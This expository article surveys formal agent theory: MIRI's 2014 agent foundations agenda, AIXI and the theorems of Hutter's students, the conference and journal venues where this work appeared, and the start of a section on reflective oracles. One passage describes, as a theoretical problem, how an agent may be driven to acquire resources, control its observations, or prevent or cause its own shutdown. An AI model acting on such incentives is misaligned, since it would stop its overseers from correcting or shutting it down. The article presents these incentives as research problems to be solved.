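# How formal theories of agents found academic venues outside the rationalist community

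## Formal agent theory and the places it is published

In economics and computer science, an agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. Formal agent theory is the attempt to define agents mathematically and prove things about them, whether they are people, firms, chess programs or imaginary machines with unlimited computing power. Some researchers do this to learn how to make advanced AI systems pursue the goals people intend, a problem known as AI alignment. Their branch of the subject is usually called agent foundations.

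Several groups have worked on formal theories of agents since about 2000. Marcus Hutter and his students built a theory of an ideal learning agent. A group led by researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used causal graphs to analyse what agents have an incentive to do. Economists, logicians and computer scientists studied programs that read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, worked on some of the same problems and on related ones. The first three groups published much of their work in academic journals and conferences, while MIRI released much of its own only in technical reports and posts on web forums.

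### The common vocabulary

All of these groups use a few terms from economics and statistics. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, with each outcome weighted by its probability if the agent takes the action:

$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

In 1738, Daniel Bernoulli proposed measuring value by an internal quantity, utility, rather than by money, and in 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern supplied the axioms. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, early AI research then settled on a closely related notion of intelligence, which rates a machine by how well its choices are likely to serve its goals.

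A policy specifies what an agent does next, or the probability of each action it might take, for every possible history of observations and actions. A prior is the set of probabilities an agent gives to its hypotheses before it has seen any evidence. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player of a game, in which no player could do better by changing its strategy while the others kept theirs.

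### Four shared questions

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) begins its account of how an ideal agent learns and acts with a prediction problem that Ray Solomonoff posed in 1964. A predictor sees one bit from its environment each turn and must predict the bits to come. The environment may be any computer program, and the prior favours simpler programs. In 2000, Hutter extended the problem to an agent that also acts. Each turn, the agent reads an input and writes an output that affects the environment, and it tries to collect as much reward as it can. Hutter's solution is the idealised agent AIXI.

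Solomonoff and Hutter both placed the agent outside the environment, connected to it only by a channel of inputs and outputs. A real machine, however, runs on hardware that is part of the world it reasons about. Nate Soares, writing for MIRI in 2018, described the study of "embedded agency" as the study of reasoners that have no crisp boundary with their environment, are smaller than it, must reason about themselves, and may contain parts that work against one another. Embedding the agent complicates the formal definitions. If any program can be the environment, then most environments do not contain the agent, and there is no standard way to identify those that do or to say which of them are simple. A deterministic agent in a deterministic world also takes exactly one action, so it is unclear what it means to ask what would have happened if it had taken another.

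Nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so nearly any objective gives an agent a reason to acquire them. An agent whose reward depends on what it observes also has a reason to take control of its observations. Soares and Fallenstein offer a toy case, the shutdown problem, which is to find preferences that make an agent shut down when someone presses a button, without giving it a reason to prevent the press or to cause it. If the reward for shutting down is too low, the agent will try to prevent the press, and if it is too high, the agent will press the button itself.

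When do agents that can inspect each other cooperate? Here theorists have a standard test case.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Two players each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses the following payoffs, with player 1's listed first.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
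|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Player 1 defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects against a cooperator gets 3, and the cooperator gets 0. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. Whatever the opponent does, switching from cooperation to defection raises a player's payoff by 1 and lowers the opponent's by 2. So both defect and get 1, although both would have got 2 by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

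That argument holds the opponent's choice fixed while the player's own choice varies. But when a deterministic program plays against an exact copy of itself, both must make the same choice, even though neither can physically affect the other, so either both get 2 or both get 1. Soares and Fallenstein argue that standard causal reasoning gets this case wrong because it recommends defection even to players who know that they run identical code. They also point out that the case quickly gets harder, for example if the other program is written in a different programming language or matches the first one's choice only 98% of the time.

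A related version of the game lets each program read the other's source code before it moves. Economists had posed this version by the 1980s, long before anyone connected it with AI alignment, as Barasz, Christiano and colleagues acknowledge in the survey of earlier work in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014).

### MIRI's 2014 agenda

In December 2014 MIRI published a research agenda by Soares and Benja Fallenstein, with six supporting papers that MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists by topic. Put as questions, the topics are these:

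1. Realistic world-models: what learning problem does an agent face when its environment contains it and computes it, and how can it locate the things its goals refer to, such as diamonds, inside its own model of physics?
2. Decision theory: how should an agent work out what would happen if it did something that it will not in fact do?
3. Logical uncertainty: how should a reasoner assign probabilities to facts that follow from what it already knows, but that it has had no time to derive?
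4. Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge: how can an agent trust a successor cleverer than itself, given that it cannot foresee everything the successor will do?
5. Corrigibility: what sort of reasoning would lead an agent to treat itself as possibly flawed, and so to accept correction?
6. Value learning: how can an agent reliably learn what to value?

Soares and Fallenstein defended this abstract programme by comparing it to Claude Shannon's work on chess, which they hoped to match for intelligent agents in general. Edgar Allan Poe had argued in 1836 that no mechanism could play chess, since no move follows from the position by necessity. In 1950 Shannon described an ideal solution in terms of trees of moves and backtracking. No computer could search the whole tree, but the idea of the tree was needed to explain why a practical shortcut ought to work.

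They chose only problems that were tractable now, specific to alignment, unsafe to hand over to AI systems later, and "uncrowded", meaning that few people were already working on them. They left out program verification, which they thought crucial, mainly because an active research community was already studying it.

MIRI published the agenda as technical report 2014–8 and later gave it the "agent foundations" title to distinguish it from a second agenda. Springer included it in an anthology on the technological singularity. From 2018, MIRI withheld much of its newer research by default, and MIRI (2024) announced that it and its Agent Foundations team were parting ways.

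### The rationalist community and its forums

MIRI's researchers could also publish on the rationalist community's own websites. The community grew up around a few blogs, above all LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, started in 2009. Its members try to reason and decide better by using probability theory and the psychology of bias, and many of them worry about advanced AI. A specialised site, the Agent Foundations Forum, opened around 2015. The AI Alignment Forum replaced it in 2018, according to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum*.

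The Alignment Forum is selective about what it publishes. According to its FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, its 50 to 100 members can post without review and promote other people's posts from LessWrong. Everyone else can post on LessWrong and hope for promotion, or submit a piece for review. The site's founders wrote that journals or conferences might once have served best. But they judged that a field that had not yet settled its methods would benefit more from a forum with immediate publication and readers' votes on quality, which they compared to peer review. By 2021, several hundred researchers had contributed about two thousand posts.

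### Journals, conferences and the rest

An academic journal takes submissions all year. An editor sends each paper to referees, specialists who usually work unpaid and anonymously, and the authors revise it until the editor accepts or rejects it. This can take a year or more. The printed version becomes the permanent version of record, and the authors may not publish the same work in another journal.

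The leading computer science conferences referee full papers and publish them in proceedings, whereas conferences in most sciences are mainly for giving talks. The founders of the Alignment Journal, a peer-reviewed venue announced in 2026, attribute the speed of conferences partly to fixed deadlines, which put pressure on both authors and referees. Papers also arrive in batches, which makes the organisers' work easier because they can recruit referees from among the authors. In *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers*, Amato, Daescu and colleagues (2025) describe refereed conferences as the primary venue for computing research, equal or preferred to journals, with acceptance rates that can fall below 20%.

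Computer scientists have had to defend their custom of publishing at conferences to university committees used to counting journal articles. The Computing Research Association's *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure* made the case in 1999, and Swarthmore's *CS Department Tenure Guidelines* now recognise conferences as the field's "typical premier" venue. However, a ranking discussed in *Mentoring Conferences Journals* placed the top conferences level with good journals but below the best ones. The custom does not extend to mathematical logic, philosophy and economics, where journal articles are still what counts.

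A workshop is a side meeting, often attached to a big conference, with light review and often no formal proceedings. A paper at a workshop held during the AAAI conference is not an AAAI paper, though the shared name can cause confusion. A preprint is a manuscript that its authors post on a public server, most often arXiv, before peer review or without seeking it. Forum posts are not refereed either, though a popular one may draw closer criticism in its comments than many journal articles receive.

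Eight venues recur in the history of agent theory.

| Venue | Full name | Field |
|---|---|---|
| UAI | Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence | Reasoning with probabilities, including causal graphs |
| COLT | Conference on Learning Theory | Mathematics of machine learning |
| ALT | International Conference on Algorithmic Learning Theory | Mathematics of machine learning, with roots in the theory of computation |
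| AAAI | Conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence | All of AI |
| ICLR | International Conference on Learning Representations | Machine learning, chiefly neural networks |
| ICML | International Conference on Machine Learning | All of machine learning |
| TARK | Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge | Knowledge and choice, across computer science, economics and philosophy |
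| JSL | Journal of Symbolic Logic | Mathematical logic |

### What referees check and what publication is worth

Amato, Daescu and colleagues (2025) write in *Hiring and Promotion Guidance for Computing Researchers* that the programme committee of a strong conference must be satisfied that a paper's claims are validated and significant enough for the venue. Validating a theorem means reading the definitions and checking the proof. Referees must also judge whether the people who attend the conference or read the journal have reason to care about the result, and they can reject a paper with a correct proof on that ground alone.

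According to ALT's *Submission instructions* for 2026, reviewers may read only the first 12 pages of a paper, so part of a long proof may go unchecked. ALT also refuses papers that have already appeared in a journal or in the proceedings of another refereed conference. Authors therefore have to choose one such venue for each paper, and with it an audience.

University hiring and promotion committees seldom have time to read everything a candidate has written, so they look at where it was published. Amato and colleagues call a venue's standing a useful but not definitive guide to quality, and complain that committees have drifted towards counting papers. A workshop paper does little to help a candidate with such a committee, and a forum post does less. The Alignment Journal's founders observe that experts who publicly critique a preprint or post in detail generally get no professional credit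 for it either.

These founders also report a common view that conferences under-serve foundational alignment research, in which their first announcement includes the theory of agents. By September 2026 the Alignment Journal had listed agent foundations among the topics it welcomed and had begun to invite selected manuscripts. For most of the period since 2000, though, anyone who proved a theorem about agents had to publish it in a venue meant for another subject or go without a venue.

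Some researchers published repeatedly in academic venues and others hardly at all, even when they worked on the same questions or for the same employer. Hutter's students and MIRI's staff both asked what an ideal reasoner would believe. DeepMind's causal analysts and MIRI's corrigibility researchers both asked when an agent has a reason to interfere with its overseers. Results also varied within MIRI. Barasz and colleagues' paper on cooperation between programs got no further than a workshop at AAAI in 2014. Critch's paper on the same subject, written at MIRI, appeared in the Journal of Symbolic Logic in 2019, as the references in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) show. Most of the six papers behind the 2014 agenda have no such venue listed.

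## AIXI and the research school around Marcus Hutter

AIXI, the idealised agent that Marcus Hutter described in 2000, weighs every computer program that could have produced its observations so far, favours the short ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Hutter, a physicist by training, and a succession of doctoral students then spent 25 years proving theorems about it. The learning-theory conferences COLT and ALT published these theorems, including some that revealed serious problems with the theory.

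### Solomonoff's prior

The starting point is Ray Solomonoff's answer to the prediction problem of 1964. Take a universal Turing machine, which is a simple mathematical model of a computer that can run any program, and feed it bits by tossing a fair coin. The tosses will spell out any particular program of $\ell$ bits with probability $2^{-\ell}$. Solomonoff's prior probability for a string of bits $x$ is the chance that the machine's output begins with $x$:

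$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\ \text{begins with}\ x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here $U$ is the machine, $p$ is a program and $\ell(p)$ is its length in bits. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has a fairly high probability because a short program prints it, while a string recording a million coin tosses almost always has a tiny probability because no program much shorter than the string prints it. To predict the bit after $x$, one compares $M(x0)$ with $M(x1)$.

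The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written $K$, is the length of the shortest program that describes it. Suppose that a computable process $\mu$, possibly involving chance, generates the data. Solomonoff's prior gives every string at least about $2^{-K(\mu)}$ times the probability that $\mu$ gives it, so the true process starts at a fixed disadvantage, which evidence can overcome. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (Hutter, 2000) restates the theorem that Solomonoff derived from this in 1978, which says that the expected squared error of the predictions, added up over an endless sequence, stays below roughly $K(\mu)\ln 2$. For a process that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the total stays below about 693 however long the sequence runs, so the errors must shrink towards zero. Switching to a different universal machine changes $K$ by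 no more than the length of a program that translates between the two.

Under this prior, $M(x0)$ and $M(x1)$ add up to slightly less than $M(x)$, because some programs print $x$ and then stop, or run forever without printing anything more. For 25 years this was mostly a technical nuisance, but it turned out to matter for embedded agents.

### The loop and the equation

Unlike Solomonoff's predictor, which only observes, Hutter's agent also acts. In cycle $t$ it takes an action $a_t$ and receives an observation $o_t$ and a numerical reward $r_t$. The environment is an unknown program that reads the actions and outputs the observations and rewards. It cannot read an action before the agent has taken it.

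Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, write AIXI's choice in cycle $t$ as one line:

$$a_t^* = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{o_t r_t} \cdots \max_{a_{t+m}} \sum_{o_{t+m} r_{t+m}} \big[r_t + \cdots + r_{t+m}\big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_{t+m})\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_{t+m} r_{t+m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

It is easiest to read from the right.

- $q$ is a candidate environment program and $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. The last sum adds up the weights $2^{-\ell(q)}$ of all the programs that, when the machine $U$ runs them on the actions $a_1$ to $a_{t+m}$, output exactly the observations and rewards $o_1 r_1$ to $o_{t+m} r_{t+m}$.
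- The square bracket is the total reward from the present cycle to the end of the agent's horizon, $m$ cycles further on.
- Each $\sum$ over an observation and a reward averages over what the environment might send back, and each $\max$ picks the agent's best reply. They alternate because the agent will see each response before it has to choose again.
- $\arg\max$ returns the action that gives the highest value, rather than the value itself.

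The actions, observations and rewards before cycle $t$ are the ones that occurred. A program that would have produced a different history fails the condition under the last sum and is excluded. The agent learns only by excluding programs in this way and has no separate learning step. The weights need not add up to 1, since dividing them all by the same total would leave the best action unchanged. Veness and colleagues say the equation draws on the ideas of eight people, from Epicurus, who advised keeping every explanation that fits the facts, to Kolmogorov and Solomonoff.

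### An example with two worlds

Suppose only two environment programs fit the history so far. World X has a program of 3 bits and World Y one of 5 bits. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, a ratio of 4 to 1.

| | World X | World Y |
|---|---|---|
| Program length | 3 bits | 5 bits |
| Share of the weight | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Reward for action A | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for action B | 0.6 | 0.6 |

An agent that looks only one cycle ahead expects $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.8$ from A and 0.6 from B, so it takes A. If the reward is 0, the program for World X is ruled out because it predicted 1, and World Y gets all the weight. The agent now expects 0 from A and still expects 0.6 from B, so it switches to B.

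Swapping the program lengths gives World X a share of only 0.2, so A's expected reward is 0.2 and the agent takes B. Because B's reward is 0.6 in both worlds, the agent learns nothing from taking it and will keep taking it forever, even if it is in World X, where A's reward is higher.

An agent that looks further ahead may try A. Over $n$ cycles, B alone earns $0.6n$. Trying A once and then choosing the better option earns $n$ with probability 0.2 and $0.6(n-1)$ with probability 0.8, for an expected total of $0.68n - 0.48$. This is larger than $0.6n$ only when $n$ exceeds 6, so an agent that plans over fewer cycles will never try A. AIXI has no separate incentive to explore, and does so only when its prior and horizon make exploring worthwhile. Most of the problems that Hutter's students later found come from this.

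### Why no computer can run it

Calculating the last sum in the equation exactly requires knowing which programs reproduce the history. Some programs run forever without printing the next symbol, and Alan Turing's result on the halting problem rules out any general method for identifying them. As a computer runs more programs for longer, the total weight it has found rises towards the true value, but it can never calculate how much is still missing.

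Hutter's first account of the theory, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, includes a cut-down agent that a computer could run in principle. The agent considers only programs of at most $l$ bits that use at most $t$ steps per cycle, and acts on the output of the program with the highest provable value. Hutter argued that it does at least as well as any other agent within the same limits. Its computing time per cycle is of the order of $t \cdot 2^l$, and the factor $2^l$ exceeds $10^{30}$ for programs of only 100 bits.

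### From a Munich flat to Springer

The 2000 preprint lists a street address in Munich but no institution. Hutter had a doctorate in theoretical particle physics and had spent five years developing algorithms at a medical software company, according to the biography in Google Play's *Marcus Hutter*. By December 2000 he had joined IDSIA, an AI research institute in Lugano, Switzerland, and condensed the preprint's roughly sixty pages into a short technical report. The report became a paper at the European Conference on Machine Learning in Freiburg in 2001. A two-page version went to a European workshop on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards.

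Hutter argued for the conference paper's central claim but did not prove it. He had proved that the weighted mixture of programs comes to predict the true environment along the path the agent actually takes. From this result, and by analogy with Solomonoff's error bounds, he wrote that "we expect AIξ to be universally optimal", using the agent's early name. In the preprint, he acknowledged difficulties in proving that the agent is optimal, and even in saying in which sense. The paper that this mainstream machine learning conference accepted therefore offered a definition, a convergence result and an argued expectation.

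At COLT in 2002, Hutter showed that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. He also showed that if some policy eventually earns the best possible average reward in every environment of a narrower class, a Bayesian agent with a prior over that class does too. Springer published the whole theory as a book, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, in 2005. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) notes that accounts of the theory were by then available in 2, 12, 60 and 300 pages.

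That paper, by Shane Legg and Hutter, turned the theory into a yardstick. Legg and Hutter collected informal definitions of intelligence from psychology and AI and boiled them down to an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then put it in symbols:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, V_\nu^\pi$$

"Universal Intelligence: A Definition of Machine Intelligence" defines a policy's score as a weighted sum of $V_\nu^\pi$, the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect in environment $\nu$, with simpler environments given more weight. AIXI has the highest possible score because it maximises this sum. The paper appeared in *Minds and Machines*, a journal read by philosophers as well as computer scientists, after an eight-page version and a poster had gone to conferences.

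### The students

Legg was Hutter's doctoral student at IDSIA and defended his thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, at the University of Lugano in June 2008. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) lists his affiliation as DeepMind Technologies, the company he had co-founded. The paper was an attempt to turn the measure into a test that a computer could run.

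Hutter left IDSIA for the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra in 2006, according to the Lifeboat Foundation, and most of his later students worked there. Tor Lattimore finished a thesis on general reinforcement learning in 2013, and Jan Leike finished *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* in 2016. Tom Everitt wrote with Leike and Hutter on decision theories for such agents before turning to causal models at DeepMind. Hutter and Joel Veness supervised Elliot Catt's thesis, *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Hutter moved to DeepMind in 2019, according to his website, *HomePage of Marcus Hutter*, and kept an honorary chair at ANU. In 2024 Hutter, David Quarel and Catt published a textbook, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*.

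The group published steadily in ordinary academic venues. The computer science bibliography dblp lists 52 journal articles and 132 conference papers by Marcus Hutter up to 2025. A student working on AIXI started with an existing notation, a set of open conjectures and a supervisor who had already published at COLT and ALT. Doctoral students also have good reason to submit to venues that hiring committees recognise.

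### Monte Carlo AIXI

The theory produced no working program in its first decade. Veness, then at the University of New South Wales, built one with four colleagues, including David Silver, who later led work on superhuman Go programs. They presented a short version of the paper, *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation*, at the AAAI conference in 2010 and published the full version in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2011.

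"A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation" replaces the two parts of the AIXI equation that are impossible to compute in practice. It replaces the sum over all programs with a mixture of small prediction trees. Each tree predicts the next bit of experience from the most recent bits, at most 96 of them, and smaller trees have more weight. An algorithm called context tree weighting computes the whole mixture quickly and exactly. The paper also replaces the alternating maxima and sums over every possible future with Monte Carlo tree search, a method already familiar from Go programs. The agent samples a few hundred or a few thousand futures and spends most of its samples on the promising ones.

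Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine small tasks without telling it the rules. The tasks included mazes, noughts and crosses against an opponent who moved at random, rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with a slight bias, and Kuhn poker, a game with three cards. On the eight smaller tasks the agent came close to the best possible score and matched or beat two other learning programs, though one of those programs could not run on noughts and crosses. At Kuhn poker the second player can average at most 1/18 of a chip per round against perfect play, and the agent reached that average after about five million cycles, taking a tenth of a second per move. Noughts and crosses took half a million cycles and about four seconds per move.

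The ninth task was a version of Pacman with about $10^{60}$ possible states, in which the agent could see only the walls beside it and whatever lay in its direct line of sight. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, as human players do to score well.

This was a fair demonstration that the equation could guide the design of a working program, but not evidence that the approach would scale. Veness and colleagues wrote that it would be unrealistic to expect their agent to handle real images or sound, because short prediction trees cannot describe them. They also had to make the agent take random actions while it was learning. In theory AIXI explores exactly as much as it should, but only with a horizon far longer than they could search in practice.

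### Does AIXI ever learn to act well?

In the 2005 book, Hutter conjectured that AIXI has a property now called weak asymptotic optimality. Roughly, an agent has this property if its average performance in any computable environment approaches that of an agent that knew the environment from the start. Laurent Orseau disproved the conjecture at ALT in 2010. No Bayesian agent with a fixed prior has the property, because such an agent eventually stops exploring. The result surprised people in the field, who had assumed that Bayesian agents balance exploration against reward in a principled way.

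In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, also presented at ALT, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) asked whether any agent, Bayesian or not, could do better. They distinguished strongly optimal agents, which act perfectly in the limit, from weakly optimal agents, which may keep making mistakes forever as long as the fraction of time they spend on them shrinks toward zero.

No agent meets the strong standard under any computable discount function (the rule for how much future rewards count). The proof needs only two actions, up and down. In one world, up always gives a reward of 1/2 and down always gives 0. A strongly optimal agent must eventually play up nearly all the time in this world, so after some point it never plays down for a long unbroken stretch. Lattimore and Hutter then build a second world that is identical until that point. After it, a long enough run of downs unlocks a reward of 1 for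 every further down. The agent never makes such a run, so it sees exactly what it would have seen in the first world. From then on, it falls short of the best policy by at least a quarter of the maximum reward.

No agent that a computer can run can meet the weak standard, because for any such agent there is an environment that runs a copy of it and gives a reward of 1 for every action except the one the copy would take. Lattimore and Hutter constructed an incomputable agent that meets the standard if it discounts the future at a constant rate, by adding bursts of exploration to an agent similar to AIXI. They also proved that under one discount function that makes an agent look further ahead as it grows older, no policy is weakly optimal, computable or not. Leike's thesis later gave a weakly optimal agent that a program can approximate by revising its answers until they settle.

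Lattimore and Hutter noticed that an agent can meet both standards by ruining itself early. If it enters an inescapable state where every reward is zero, it counts as optimal from then on, because no agent could do better from there.

### Bad priors

Solomonoff's predictor works with any universal machine, because changing the machine adds only a fixed number of errors. Hutter's early papers treated AIXI's dependence on the machine as slight. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), presented at COLT, showed that the choice of machine can determine how AIXI behaves.

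Leike and Hutter's main construction is the dogmatic prior. It assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and it starts from any computable policy and a small number $\varepsilon$. They define an environment that behaves like AIXI's usual mixture of programs as long as the agent follows the policy, and gives zero reward forever after the first departure from it, an outcome they call hell. The dogmatic prior gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and the usual mixture a weight of $\varepsilon/2$. It is still a universal prior, because every computable environment keeps some positive weight.

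While the agent follows the policy, the threatening environment and the usual mixture predict exactly the same observations, so no evidence changes their relative weights. The threatening environment keeps a weight of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is about 91% when $\varepsilon = 0.1$. An agent that departs from the policy can then expect a reward of at most about 0.09, so it will follow the policy as long as the policy's expected reward is above 0.1. If the policy is to guess every third bit of a sequence correctly and the rest wrongly, the agent will do that forever, even though random guessing would get about half the bits right.

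This is a harsher version of the swapped example with World X and World Y, since the untested action now looks catastrophic as well as unpromising. A longer horizon no longer helps, because an agent in hell can never leave. Agents with very short horizons avoid the problem. An AIXI that maximizes only the next reward still predicts sequences well, because the threat of future punishment doesn't affect its choices.

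Such machines are hard to rule out as unnatural. Leike and Hutter considered requiring that the chosen machine and some standard machine can each simulate the other with a short translator. But a standard program needs only four extra bits to run on the dogmatic machine when $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and the translator in the other direction is short whenever the dogma is simple. The requirement also doesn't specify which machine should be the standard. Markus Müller had earlier tried to define natural machines by how readily machines simulate one another at random, but his attempt ended in a proof that the distribution he was looking for does not exist.

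The measure of intelligence fails along with the agent because it also depends on the choice of machine. An AIXI built on a dogmatic machine can score close to the lowest possible value when a different machine sets the weights. For any computable policy, some machine gives it close to the highest possible score, and Leike and Hutter point out that this includes the policy of doing nothing.

Pareto optimality is no more useful as a criterion, because every policy is Pareto optimal, including AIXI. Suppose that another policy does at least as well as a given policy in every environment and better in one. The two must then choose different actions after some history. Consider an environment that replays that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the given policy's action and 0 forever otherwise. This environment is computable even if the policy is not, because it has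 to store only one history and one action. The other policy does worse in it, which contradicts the assumption. Leike and Hutter call such environments "buddy environments".

They concluded that every known optimality result for AIXI is either trivial or dependent on the choice of machine, so AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. The remedy they discuss is extra exploration, as in an agent from Lattimore's thesis, but that agent has to take actions it knows are very likely to be harmful or dangerous. They left open what a good standard of optimality would be.

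### Uptake and critics

A good deal of this work reached the people who build AI systems through the researchers themselves. Legg, Hutter, Orseau and Cole Wyeth, a younger researcher on AIXI, co-wrote the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026). The report presents AIXI as the theoretical upper limit of machine intelligence, but concedes that "arguably modern AI developments are not mainly driven by Universal AI theory". It compares the theory to thermodynamics, which does not explain how to build an engine.

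Genewein and colleagues argue that the theory helps explain why current methods work. Developers train a language model to predict text as accurately as possible, and accurate prediction amounts to compression. Genewein and colleagues see this as a rough, resource-limited version of Solomonoff's scheme, to which one would then add planning. They call the argument incomplete and inconclusive. The theory may also explain the success of large predictive models only in hindsight, since nobody needed it to invent them.

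Elsewhere in machine learning, AIXI serves mostly as a reference point. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025), a paper on agents much smaller than their environments, introduces AIXI in an appendix. Theorists still extend it. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes a version that predicts future reward directly instead of predicting observations, and *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) connects Solomonoff's prior to singular learning theory, a branch of statistics with its own measure of model simplicity.

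The sharpest outside criticism comes from the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025). In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, they welcome the attempt to define intelligence as good decision-making across many environments, but reject its foundation in Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer the simplest explanation. They know of no serious reason to think that simpler environments are more likely to be real, and they doubt that "simple" has a definite meaning. They cite Thomas Ferguson, who wrote in his 1967 textbook that problems with a best decision rule are rare and uninteresting.

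Dominitz and Manski's objection to Solomonoff's predictor overlooks that the error bound holds for every computable process, though the bound is larger for complicated ones. Using the prior therefore doesn't require believing that the world is simple. Tom Sterkenburg's defence of simplicity in statistical learning, which they cite, doesn't require that belief either. Their objection is much stronger against the intelligence measure, where the weights determine how much each environment counts towards the score. Leike and Hutter had already shown that changing the weights can give almost any policy the top score.

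Genewein and colleagues reply that the prior is not arbitrary, since it can be derived from first principles. They acknowledge a different objection, that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong test for a system that has to work in this one. They also grant that the choice of machine may cause problems in practice, and suggest training a predictor on plenty of real data instead of choosing a machine by hand. They still call AIXI optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the same prior, which is true by definition.

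### AIXI inside its own world

No environment program can contain AIXI, because the programs are computable and AIXI is not. Researchers interested in embedded agents, at MIRI and elsewhere, had long cited this as a basic defect. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) set out to prove exactly where AIXI fails as an embedded agent. They compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who presses buttons, watches the screen, and has no reason to think the game is computing the player.

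The obvious repair is to treat actions the same way as observations. Solomonoff's prior can cover the whole interleaved record of actions and observations, as if a single program had generated it, so the agent predicts its own actions as well as the world's responses. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent joint AIXI. They write that people usually assume it fails, but that nobody seems to have analysed it in detail.

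Ordinary AIXI treats the agent's actions as inputs and weights each program only by how well it predicts the observations and rewards. Joint AIXI also weights programs by how well they predict the actions, so the agent treats its own choices as evidence about which world it lives in.

Joint AIXI can fail in a very simple environment, where the agent outputs one bit per cycle and the reward is a copy of that bit. Ordinary AIXI learns this quickly, since the copying program is short and never wrong. But there is a sequence of actions on which joint AIXI's predictions never settle on the right answer, and the joint probability they assign to the true rewards falls to zero. The proof uses a theorem that Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane published at ALT in 2011. They showed that there is a sequence in which every second bit repeats the one before it, yet Solomonoff's predictor fails to become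 certain of the repeats.

The predictions fail to converge because the probabilities in Solomonoff's prior can add up to less than 1 at each step. Rescaling them to add up to 1 makes the predictions converge in the copying world and in every deterministic computable environment. The missing probability must therefore belong to programs that print the action and then nothing, rather than to programs that predict the wrong reward. Whether rescaling also works in environments that involve chance is an open problem, and Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely.

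Wyeth and Hutter's negative result is limited because the proof relies on a harmful sequence of actions that no computer could generate, picked specifically to defeat the predictor. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and might never produce such a sequence, so nobody yet knows whether it would behave well in reasonable environments. Wyeth and Hutter have shown that the obvious repair comes with no guarantee, a problem Hutter's original design avoided by treating actions as inputs.

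Wyeth and Hutter also review more elaborate repairs. In 2012 Orseau and Mark Ring described an agent that is only a stretch of bits inside the environment's computation. Wyeth and Hutter think this theory makes too few assumptions to be useful. In 2023 Catt and colleagues presented Self-AIXI, an agent that is uncertain about its own policy, at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extended self-prediction to worlds with several agents. Wyeth and Hutter give the most praise to a repair from MIRI that relies on reflective oracles, which they call excellent and perhaps underappreciated.

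## The grain of truth problem and reflective oracles

Reflective oracles, the repair to AIXI that Wyeth and Hutter praised most, began at MIRI as a way for ideal agents to reason about one another. In 2016 two MIRI researchers and one of Hutter's students applied them to the grain of truth problem, which had been open in game theory since 1993, and published the result at UAI.

### Learning to play an equilibrium

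The definition of a Nash equilibrium does not explain how players would come to play one. Kalai and Lehrer's *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993) offered an explanation for games that the same players repeat forever. Each player knows its own payoffs, sees every move, and starts with some probability for each strategy its opponents might follow. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule and always plays the best response to them. Kalai and Lehrer proved that such players eventually predict one another accurately and play close to an equilibrium if their beliefs are compatible with the strategies actually in play. Beliefs meet this condition if each player starts by giving the others' true strategies some positive probability, however small, which Kalai and Lehrer called "a grain of truth". The equilibrium is an approximate one, called an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no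 player could gain more than ε by changing its strategy.

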